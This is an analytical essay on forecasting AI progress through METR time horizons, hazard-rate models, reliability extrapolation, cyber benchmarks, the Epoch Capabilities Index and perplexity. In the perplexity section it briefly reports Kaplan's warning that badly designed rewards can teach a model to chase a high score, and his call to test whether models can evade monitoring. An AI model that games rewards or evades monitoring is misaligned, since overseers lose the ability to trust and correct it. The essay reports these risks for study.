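A sigmoid diverges slowly from the exponential it initially follows. It is at half the exponential's value at the inflection point and a fifth two doubling times later. METR's confidence interval for a single AI model often extends a factor of two in each direction, so a sigmoid is hard to recognise until it is at or past its inflection point. If the ceiling were 270 hours, ten times the November 2026 horizon, it would have lowered that horizon by only about 10%. But at a doubling time of 3.6 months, a fivefold shortfall would appear about seven months after the inflection point, so a plateau would soon become detectable.

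*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with an item-response model fitted to data up to December 2025. Moss tried an exponential curve, two superexponential curves and one that levels off. All four predicted the task results equally well, with a Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities) of 0.067, but their forecasts were very different. The curve that levels off almost never reached a one-month horizon.

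METR staff objected that some of these curves would probably fit the data back to 2019 poorly. Moss then added the older data and still found little difference between the curves. The harder tasks and newer AI models of 2026 have made low ceilings implausible. To choose between continued exponential growth and a ceiling of several hundred hours, however, forecasters need evidence about what drives the trend.

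### Half-lives and failure rates

It is not obvious why an AI model that can do one day's work should fail at two days' work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation: an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes counted in human time. The chance of success then falls like the amount of a radioactive material that is left over time:

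p = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Doubling the length of any task squares the chance of success. This pattern would arise if a task were a chain of steps that the agent all had to get right, and if it rarely recovered from a mistake.

Ord judged by eye that this curve fit METR's data about as well as the logistic curve, with one parameter per AI model instead of two. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared the two curves on a different set of problems, which combine mathematics and programming, and found that both ranked AI models similarly and gave horizons of similar size. The curve fit human performance less well. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks. A constant failure rate would imply 6% success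 at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time.

Hamilton (2026) then tested a more flexible curve, the Weibull, which survival analysts use for failure rates that change over time:

p = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

The parameter s sets the time scale. If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if κ is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values of κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI models and about 0.37 for people. Ord withdrew the earlier hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and accepted that agents' failure rates probably decline.

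*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, November 2026) showed that horizon curves cannot support that conclusion either, because they mix tasks of different difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 10 hours on the other half, and its failure rate stays constant during each task. Its overall 50% horizon is 2.6 hours, and a single half-life of that length would predict a 7% success rate on 10-hour tasks. The actual success rate is 25%, because the agent completes half of the easier ones. Anyone who fitted one curve to all the tasks would wrongly conclude that the failure rate falls over time.

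Zhao proved that any logistic curve of METR's kind with a slope β of 1 or less could come from tasks with constant failure rates, a possibility Ord had raised in a footnote in 2025. The same curve could also come from tasks in which the failure rate rises, and more data of the same kind would not help distinguish between the two explanations.

Under some assumptions, repeated runs of the same task can help show how the failure rate changes within a task. Two runs will often have different outcomes if failures are random, and will tend to have the same outcome if failures depend on the task. Zhao estimated the change in the failure rate from how often runs had the same outcome in METR's data, and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any of the AI models. For the five strongest AI models on the old task suite, the estimates pointed to a rising rate. On the new suite, they pointed to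 a rising rate for nine of the ten strongest when Zhao used all the tasks, but for none of the ten when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

Even the clearer results could arise either because mistakes compound as an agent works or because long tasks are harder in ways that human completion times don't fully reflect. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to see the same task at several lengths, which METR's data don't include.

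### Extrapolating to 80% and 99% reliability

To estimate the 80% horizon, forecasters need only the curve that relates success to task length, averaged over the tasks that matter to them, not an explanation of why agents fail. METR has some data in this range but cautions that its 80% horizon is not an independent measurement (METR, 2026). The logistic curve has only two parameters, so better results on very hard tasks can flatten the curve and reduce the 80% horizon.

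Results on easy tasks can distort the curve too. When METR counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 50% horizon fell because the fitted curve became steeper without the occasional failures on easy tasks.

Moss argued that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Moss estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this gave an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length and 0.8 minutes on randomly chosen tasks. METR's estimate was 15 minutes.

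The tenfold claim is probably too strong. METR staff replied that their curve already includes easy and hard tasks of each length, and Moss conceded that METR's method does not measure success on average tasks. A statistician who works with METR used a similar method and got 80% horizons about twice METR's. He suggested that Moss had mistaken errors in the estimated human times for real differences in difficulty. Even if Moss is right, the correction shifts the forecasts by only about a year, because it lowers all the horizons together.

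Some evidence suggests that the 80% horizon will keep growing at the same rate as the 50% horizon. In METR's tests on held-out tasks, a single slope for all AI models gave better predictions than a separate slope for each one. With a common slope, the two horizons grow at the same rate, so if growth continues, AI models will eventually reach 80% reliability on tasks of the length they now complete with 50% reliability.

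The length of the wait depends on the curve. The following table starts from a 50% horizon of 27 hours and assumes that horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Wait until the 99% horizon is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 22 months |
| Weibull, κ = 0.9 | 7.7 hours | 15 minutes | 24 months |
| Logistic, β = 0.8 | 4.8 hours | 5 minutes | 30 months |
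| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes | 37 months |

The four curves' 80% horizons differ by a factor of two, and their 99% horizons by a factor of 17. All four plausibly describe success rates near the 50% horizon, so the differences at 99% come almost entirely from the choice of formula. Assuming the older seven-month doubling time, Ord estimated that it would take about four years to reach 99% success and two more years for each additional nine of reliability.

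Some forecasters judge AI models against human reliability, which also falls on longer tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* finds that the length of the longest task on which AI models are at least as reliable as METR's human testers doubles every 1.9 months. This length is the point where the curves of AI and human reliability against task length cross. When the curves are nearly parallel, a small improvement in the models moves that point a long way.

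Running an agent several times and keeping a result that passes a check makes it much more reliable if its failures are random, but helps little if it always fails on certain tasks. METR's data suggest a mixture of the two. Zhao cites a calculation by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría that the horizon for succeeding four times out of four is about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. It would be four times shorter if the failure rate were constant and the tasks were equally difficult.

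Marcus correctly objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's chart contains no data at 95% or 99% success. AI models also sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial, and none of the curves in the table allow for this. If an AI model fails 2% of even the shortest tasks, it has no 99% horizon, however long its 50% horizon becomes. To give it one, its developer would have to reduce those failures directly.

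## Other tests and other kinds of task

METR's tasks are mostly software problems with automatic scoring, so anyone using them to forecast progress in research or office work has to assume that AI is improving at a similar rate there. The available tests partly support that assumption. In most fields researchers have checked, the length of task that models can handle doubles every few months, though the lengths differ by as much as a hundredfold between fields. In a few fields, task length has so little to do with difficulty that a time horizon is almost useless.

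### Horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the horizon method to nine existing benchmarks, in fields such as maths contests, science questions, computer use and self-driving. METR mostly reused published scores. It estimated how long each question takes a person and then fitted its usual curve, with one addition for multiple-choice tests, the probability c of guessing the right answer:

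p = c + (1 − c)/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, and one number cannot determine both the horizon h and the slope β. In those cases METR set β to its average on the software suite and solved for h. With that β, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

For software, maths contests and science questions, the best models of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and these were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating websites and desktop programs were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. A fiftyfold gap is 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling these skills were about two years behind. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly. Its horizon doubled about every 20 months, and at that rate closing a fiftyfold gap would take more than nine years.

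The human times are the weakest part of this comparison. For AIME, an American maths contest with 15 questions in three hours, METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, which puts the longest at about 24 minutes. It then divided each time by the chance that a strong contestant solves the question, which it put at 10% for the last one. This turns 24 minutes into four hours, although nobody works on the question for that long. METR also warns that many of its horizons lie outside the range of task lengths in the benchmark.

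The chosen fields are probably also ones where progress is fast. Benchmark tasks are usually cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on, and people tend to build benchmarks for skills that are about to improve. None of the nine benchmarks tests the main skills of managers or nurses, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States.

METR could not get a meaningful horizon from questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for clips under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video. But a question about an hour-long film may depend on two short scenes, and a person with a video player can skip to them. METR therefore ran a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, on 3,000 questions with the relevant segments marked, and the length of those segments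 barely affected its success either. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, price was also a poor measure of difficulty, since o1's success rate had no significant relation to what the job paid.

METR drops a benchmark from the main comparison if, for more than half of the models, doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by less than 28%. In some of the best evidence about ordinary work, the increase is well below that threshold.

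### Text-based work

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, took more than 6,000 job tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue and kept only those with a substantial text component on which AI could plausibly save time. They gave examples of these tasks to 41 models. People with experience of the work estimated how long each example would take and rated the models' answers from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 means a manager would accept the answer without edits.

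On tasks that take people an hour and a half, frontier models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The length of task that models could do at a fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months. That is faster than METR's latest figure of 3.6 months, but the comparison is misleading because of how the doubling time is calculated:

doubling time = (fall in log-odds when the task doubles in length)/(rise in log-odds per month)

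The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. In these data they rose by a modest amount, about 0.03 a month. The doubling time is short because the log-odds fell by only about 0.08 with each doubling of task length. A task ten times as long lowered the success rate by only 6.6 percentage points from an average of 60%. When Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's data in the same way, success fell four times as steeply with task length. With that slope, the same monthly improvement would have given a doubling time of about 11 months.

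For this reason Mertens and colleagues prefer to describe progress by the success rate, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. Horizons are also hard to interpret when the curve is this flat. Their fit implies a 50% horizon of more than 20 hours in mid-2024, when METR's 50% horizon was well under one hour. Yet the 80% horizon from the same fit never rose above about five minutes.

The shape of the curve determines how suddenly a task becomes feasible for AI. If the slope is like GPT-5's on METR's tasks, raising success from 20% to 80% on tasks of a fixed length takes five doublings of the horizon, or 18 months at the latest doubling rate. At the pace Mertens and colleagues measured, the same rise would take seven or eight years. They expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most of their tasks by 2030, but treat this as a fast scenario because growth in compute may slow. Scores on *GDPval*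 (2025), OpenAI's test of professional tasks from 44 occupations, also rose roughly linearly.

The slope for computing and mathematical jobs was close to the average, so the subject of the tasks does not explain the flat curve. Errors in the workers' time estimates would have to be implausibly large, typically 5.5-fold, to account for the difference from METR. Mertens and colleagues suspect that METR's tasks are less forgiving, because a program either works or it doesn't. The design of their own study may also contribute, because each prompt contained all the information the model needed and answers could not exceed 700 words. If a report takes a person ten hours because most of the facts are in other people's files, a model that is given those facts has much less to do.

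### Cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures horizons on tasks such as finding and exploiting security weaknesses. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time of 4.7 months for the 80% horizon, estimated in February 2026 from models released since late 2024. Leaving out any one model gave figures between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

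Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at the six tasks that take experts more than eight hours. AISI's suite was therefore nearly saturated, like METR's January suite, and AISI could not tell whether the two models marked the start of a faster trend.

These horizons also depend on how much computation the tester allows. AISI stops each attempt at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and without the cap the success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. A study by the research firm Lyptus, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. In that study, GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten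 million. At that doubling time, the same increase would take about ten months. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a fixed cap probably understates the growth rate as well as the horizon.

AISI has since relied more on ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must break into and take over. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved AISI's hardest range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The result confirms that progress in 2026 was fast, but a handful of ranges is too few to estimate a doubling time.

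METR's suite also contains some cyber tasks, so results on cyber tasks are only a partly independent check. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizons since late 2024, close to its own figure for cyber tasks. The two results support each other on technical work at a computer but have little bearing on law or nursing.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Timing people is slow and expensive, and most benchmarks have no human times. The ECI does without them by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark from the models' scores:

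score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's formula, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model with C equal to D scores 50%. C, D and α are unknown in advance, so a computer searches for the values that best fit all the scores at once.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out a method for comparing models that never took the same test. If an old model and a newer one share one benchmark, and the newer one shares another with the latest model, all three can be compared. The method makes no assumption about how capability changes over time or with training compute, so the fit could have produced a trend that curved or levelled off.

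According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The size of a point is arbitrary, but on an older version of the scale, Epoch AI put the annual gain at 0.6 units, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

METR's formula has the same structure, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. The main difference is that METR gets difficulty from a clock. The rule of thumb that Naam cites, five ECI points to one doubling of the 80% horizon, can therefore be written as

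h80 = constant × 2^(ECI/5).

By this rule, the current ECI trend implies a doubling time of 4.3 months, close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's data. The ECI chart is straight and the horizon chart curves upwards because each ECI point corresponds to a fixed percentage increase in minutes. By the same rule, 6 points a year would be a doubling every ten months, so reasoning training accounts for a large part of the recent speed. The agreement between the two scales is weaker evidence than it looks, because a conversion rule has to come from models that have scores on both.

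### Whether capability itself is exponential

The same progress can thus appear as a straight line or an exponential curve. Nobody can say which one describes capability itself, because no measure of AI has units that represent the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale, the way a kilogram always represents the same amount of mass.

In the ECI, the function σ determines the spacing between models. For every benchmark with the same α, it makes the step from 50% to 90% nearly as large as the step from 90% to 99%. Other S-shaped functions can fit the scores about as well while giving somewhat different gaps between models, so the data support the order of the models much more firmly than the distances between them.

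The tests also change as the models do. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's horizon accelerated by 40% in October 2024. But many of the benchmarks added since 2024 test maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do best, and they separate models more sharply than older benchmarks do. This shift may explain some of the ECI's acceleration. METR's suite similarly joins a set of tasks that take seconds to a set that take minutes or hours, so both measures could speed up at about the same time for reasons unrelated to the models.

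This explanation fits METR's later data less well. GPT-4's horizon was already longer than the seconds-long tasks in 2023, yet on the January suite the doubling time was still shorter for models released since 2024 than for those released since 2023.

The problem of units applies to time horizon too, even though a minute is a fixed length. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and that time tends to multiply as tasks get harder. The outside contractors who fixed issues in METR's code were many times slower than its regular maintainers, but few people would call them many times less capable. If each equal step in difficulty multiplies the human time by a constant factor, a model that improves by equal steps will have a horizon that grows exponentially. On METR's suite, solving about 6% more of the tasks corresponds to one doubling of the horizon.

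Treating the horizon as a literal amount of capability also has strange consequences. Any doubling adds as much as all the growth before it, and Claude Opus 4.6's horizon on the January suite was more than twice that of Opus 4.5. The step between those two releases would therefore be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

The best reply is that human time is useful in practice whether or not it measures capability. Employers buy work by the hour, and someone planning for AI wants to know when a model can take over a job that takes a person a month. Forecasting that date requires only that the horizon keep growing at the same rate. A two-hour horizon need not represent twice the capability of a one-hour horizon, and the date is the same whether the chart uses minutes or their logarithm.

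That reply is convincing for software, where the time humans need predicts models' success well on average, despite the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. It does not justify using the horizon where task length hardly affects success, as with video questions and most of the office tasks that Mertens and colleagues studied. It also does not justify converting freely between the ECI and the horizon. Extending the ECI line and the horizon curve gives the same date only if five ECI points still equal one doubling of the horizon for tasks that take weeks or months, and nobody has tested models on enough tasks of that length to check.

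### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that needs no tasks at all. Before a language model learns to follow instructions or reason at length, it goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text that it has not seen:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(i)

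N is the number of tokens, and p(i) is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. Developers also call this average the loss, and a lower loss is better.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on the company's own code. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics that OpenAI had been using as tests. If these figures use natural logarithms, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 means the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 40% to 47%. Pachocki expects further major abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only once they can monitor AI behaviour well enough.

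The measure appeals to forecasters because it doesn't saturate as a benchmark does and has stayed in use since GPT-2. But some of the text is inherently unpredictable, so log-perplexity has a floor above zero, and no one knows where it is. OpenAI expects smaller improvements in perplexity to correspond to larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor. A chart of log-perplexity could therefore flatten while progress continued or even sped up.

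The more serious weakness, which Pachocki concedes, is that perplexity leaves out reasoning. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Over much of that period, METR's horizon for OpenAI's models grew more than thirtyfold, and perplexity alone would have shown almost none of that growth.

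Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to it as the basis for a limit. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI:

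| Model | Log-perplexity | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan also argued that developers could game a loss limit, and that it would lead them to use more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue a high score. Kaplan prefers combining several checks, including an index such as the ECI and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring.

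Developers also use different text and split it into tokens differently, which makes their perplexities hard to compare. Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's own curve is a measurement artefact, according to thezvi, who doubts it.

Perplexity is still useful for separating the sources of progress. From 2023 to late 2025, OpenAI's gains came almost entirely from post-training. Its models' perplexity began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and dropped steeply in 2026, which the company attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. If post-training keeps producing gains while pretraining also improves, time horizons could grow faster than they did when only one was improving.

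## Performance on real work

Researchers choose test tasks partly because they can score them. OpenAI and Google have published how often AI agents succeed on work assigned by the companies' own staff. On this work, the agents handle much shorter tasks than on METR's chart, and how fast the length of those tasks is growing depends on the success rate required.

### Trials with software developers

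In an early comparison of this kind in 2025, METR gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 real issues in projects they knew well and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, but believed it had made them faster. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* compares the slowdown with the rising time horizons of the same years.

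The slowdown is compatible with METR's tests, in which the best model of February 2025 had a one-hour horizon. Those tests measure a task's length by how long it takes people who are new to the project, and on METR's own code such people took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers. The issues in the trial took about two hours on average, long enough that a model of that period would usually have failed on its own.

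METR published a follow-up on 24 February 2026. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and newly recruited developers took 4% less. METR considered these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some withheld tasks from the study that they did not want to do by hand. Both probably made AI look less useful than it was. The first trial's 19% slowdown applies to the models of early 2025, and the follow-up does not establish how large the gain had become a year later.

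### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has estimated how often its coding agents finish the tasks that its researchers give them, whereas a productivity trial measures how much AI helps a person. It published its first figures in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), and a longer series in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. From March to October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

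The task lengths are estimates, as they are for many of METR's longest tasks. For the September report, OpenAI sorted tasks by how long they would probably have taken a person and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded. It left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain and any point on the chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI revised the method for November.

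EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) explains that the November rates count only tasks that an agent finished without human intervention. This matters most for long tasks, because more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data involved at least one intervention. The restriction also helps to explain how OpenAI could announce in September that it had an automated "research intern", capable of well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction, and OpenAI's definition includes no success rate.

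Results also vary widely between kinds of work, which the averages don't show. The figures in the table are OpenAI's own, except the two for technical questions and training environments, which come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on ixbt.com.

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
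| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

In broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure between August and October. Some of the spread may come from measuring difficulty by human time, since a person who watches a training run for four hours may need to make only a few decisions.

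The spread in success rates makes the trend harder to interpret, because researchers can change which tasks they delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that such changes may explain part of the improvement. If agents succeeded on 79% of monitoring tasks and 30% of everything else, an increase in monitoring from 10% to 40% of tasks would raise the overall rate from 35% to 50% with no improvement in the models. The September report found notable growth between January and August in monitoring and technical help, which have the highest success rates in the table.

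But OpenAI's researchers were also delegating higher-level work than before. If that work is harder than other work of the same length, the success rates understate how much the models improved. On balance, the success rates could overstate or understate the improvement.

Unnoticed mistakes would bias the success rates upwards. According to TechRadar, assignments that look complete can contain errors that take people a lot of work to correct. A classifier that judges success from the record of a session could miss some of these errors.

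Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. The chart covers only one period, so its level can be compared with OpenAI's, but it shows no trend.

### The gap between real work and the benchmark

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam uses both companies' charts to argue that forecasters badly overestimate what AI can do. Naam puts the 80% success horizon at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Ambiguous or impossible requests matter a great deal at high success rates. For example, if a tenth of requests were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall.

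For comparison, Naam converts ECI scores into METR-style 80% horizons. The results are roughly nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's figure, and roughly six hours, 41 times Google's. Naam accepts that an expert may work up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, but thinks the gaps are too large for that to explain.

Part of the excess comes from the conversion. The longest 80% horizon on METR's chart in May 2026 was about 4 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours at 50% success would correspond to 4.8 hours at 80% if the curve were as steep as GPT-5's. That is 18 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, and 18-fold is the largest difference METR found between contractors and maintainers. So familiarity with the code could just about account for the gap at OpenAI. It could not account for the 32-fold gap at Google, although Naam did not adjust Google's figure upward.

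For a forecast, whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. Naam argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predict. At METR's latest rate, the horizon would have slightly more than doubled in those four months.

OpenAI's two published length bands allow a rough check. The calculation below uses OpenAI's percentages but is not a result that OpenAI or Naam published. It treats every task in a band as having the band's middle length on a logarithmic scale, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter band and 5.7 for the longer one. It then puts METR's logistic curve through the two points for each month. For October, the log-odds of success are

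ln(0.46/0.54) = −0.16 and ln(0.35/0.65) = −0.62.

They fall by 0.46 when the task doubles in length, and dividing by ln 2 gives a slope β of 0.66. In March they fell by 0.69, which gives a β of 1.0. The two curves imply these horizons:

| Success rate | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.5 hours | 12 hours | 3 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

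On these curves, the 50% horizon grew nearly as fast as on METR's tests, but the 80% horizon grew very slowly. The October curve is flatter than the March one because the odds of success improved more on longer tasks. The 80% horizon matches Naam's 16 minutes, though partly by coincidence, since Naam's figure includes the upward adjustment.

The 80% row is also by far the least certain, because it extends the curve to tasks less than a seventh as long as the shortest in the two bands. If October's rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 36 minutes and would have doubled in a little under five months. A modest change in the tasks researchers delegate could move the rate that much.

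A single slope for both months fits almost as well. With a β of 0.83, the curves come within 1.5 points of each of OpenAI's four percentages, and horizons at every success rate double every 3.5 months, close to METR's 3.6. METR also found that a common slope gave better predictions on held-out tasks. The two bands are therefore consistent with both an 80% horizon that has almost stalled and one that is growing as fast as the benchmark.

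Naam used OpenAI's monthly charts, which cover more task lengths, so the claim of slow growth at 80% deserves more weight than these two bands alone would justify. But it covers four months in which both the models and the mix of tasks were changing.

The evidence at 50% is firmer because that point lies close to the data. METR's 27 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours. If OpenAI's estimates describe staff who know its code, that ratio is within the range of 5 to 18 that METR measured, and the two sources roughly agree.

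How reliable an agent needs to be depends on how hard it is to check the agent's work. A researcher who can see within a minute that an agent has failed loses little by letting it try, and can benefit from a 46% success rate. If the researcher would discover a mistake only after weeks of further work, even 80% may be too low.

### Objections to METR's tasks

Naam's critique is about how benchmark results carry over to the workplace. Witkin and Marcus also question the benchmark itself, and their objections concern both the level of its results and the trend.

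Witkin first questions how realistic METR's tasks are, citing METR's own list of differences between them and ordinary work. A program can score every task. The agent does not have to cooperate or compete with anyone, rarely has to conserve a limited resource, and can usually recover from a single mistake. Its surroundings mostly stay the same unless it changes them. METR broke these differences into 16 "messiness" factors and scored the tasks on them. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin argues that this should have been METR's main result.

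METR itself published that breakdown in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of Kwa and colleagues' paper, which found that models did worse on messy tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. The 30% figure also dates from a time when the best 50% horizon was about an hour. Messiness is therefore a good reason to discount the horizon, but a weaker reason to expect slower growth. METR's announcement of the results, which has the same title, warned that models could not reliably do even the work of a remote executive assistant, and that the link to real-world impact was unclear.

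Automatic scoring can also pass work that people would reject. SWE-bench is a benchmark of software fixes drawn from public projects. *ai time horizons double every seven months metr study shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed its tests, because of poor code quality or breaches of the project's conventions. If that share held for tasks of every length, even an agent that nearly always passed the tests would have less than half of its work accepted, and so would have no 50% horizon. A horizon therefore depends heavily on who decides that a task is finished, although the maintainers' standard is severe, since a person can often fix a breach of convention quickly.

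Witkin's strongest criticism is of METR's figures for how long the tasks take people. METR found most of its 140 testers through its employees' professional contacts, and each task in the 2025 suite had only about three successful attempts. METR also paid testers $50 to $100 an hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly.

METR used bonuses to offset the incentive to work slowly. On a task that took testers four hours on average, someone paid $100 an hour would earn an extra $200 for succeeding and another $400 for being the fastest. With a one-in-three chance of being fastest, the second bonus was worth about $133, or 80 minutes of ordinary pay. This gave testers some reason to hurry, but they did not lose much by working slowly.

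If the human testers were slow, every horizon would be too long. But ErnestScribbler's reanalysis suggests that the doubling time would hardly change unless the error grew with task length. Witkin's point about the small and unusual sample therefore weakens claims such as "AI can do 27 hours of work" more than it weakens the evidence for the trend.

Some of METR's tasks might also have appeared in the models' training data. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the 2025 suite and found that 11 contained tasks with public solutions. In another 10, the tasks were public but the solutions were not. Models that had memorised answers would appear to have longer horizons than they do. When METR later excluded its public tasks, most models' horizons hardly changed, which makes this less of a concern.

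Marcus accepts that the models have improved at software but disputes what people infer from this. He argues that the 50% bar is arbitrary and low, and that a software engineer may be responsible for projects that last months or years. On METR's tasks, the 80% horizons have grown about as fast as the 50% horizons, which answers part of this objection. OpenAI's figures don't settle whether the same is true of real work.

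Marcus also attributes much of the recent progress to tools, such as programs that run and check code, and expects them to help less where no formal check exists. METR tests each model together with its scaffold, so the trend it reports includes any gains from better tools. Anyone who extends the trend assumes that those gains will continue too.

*The latest AI scaling graph*, an earlier essay by Marcus and Ernest Davis, challenged the use of human time as a measure of difficulty. One of METR's tasks was to write software that matches payments across time zones and currencies. The specification ran to 3,000 words, and experts took an average of 23 hours 37 minutes. Few jobs come with such complete instructions, so an agent that can do this task might fail at a quicker one whose requirements nobody has written down. METR's best defence is that human time predicts agents' success well on average,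 but this holds only for work like METR's own tasks.

Soon after the release of o3 in April 2025, Marcus and Davis also dismissed a forecast circulating online that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest cognitive tasks longer than an hour. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents could finish only 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks alone, so on that evidence they were right. By October the figure was 46%, so the forecast may have been too early by a year or less.

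### Tasks that require judgement

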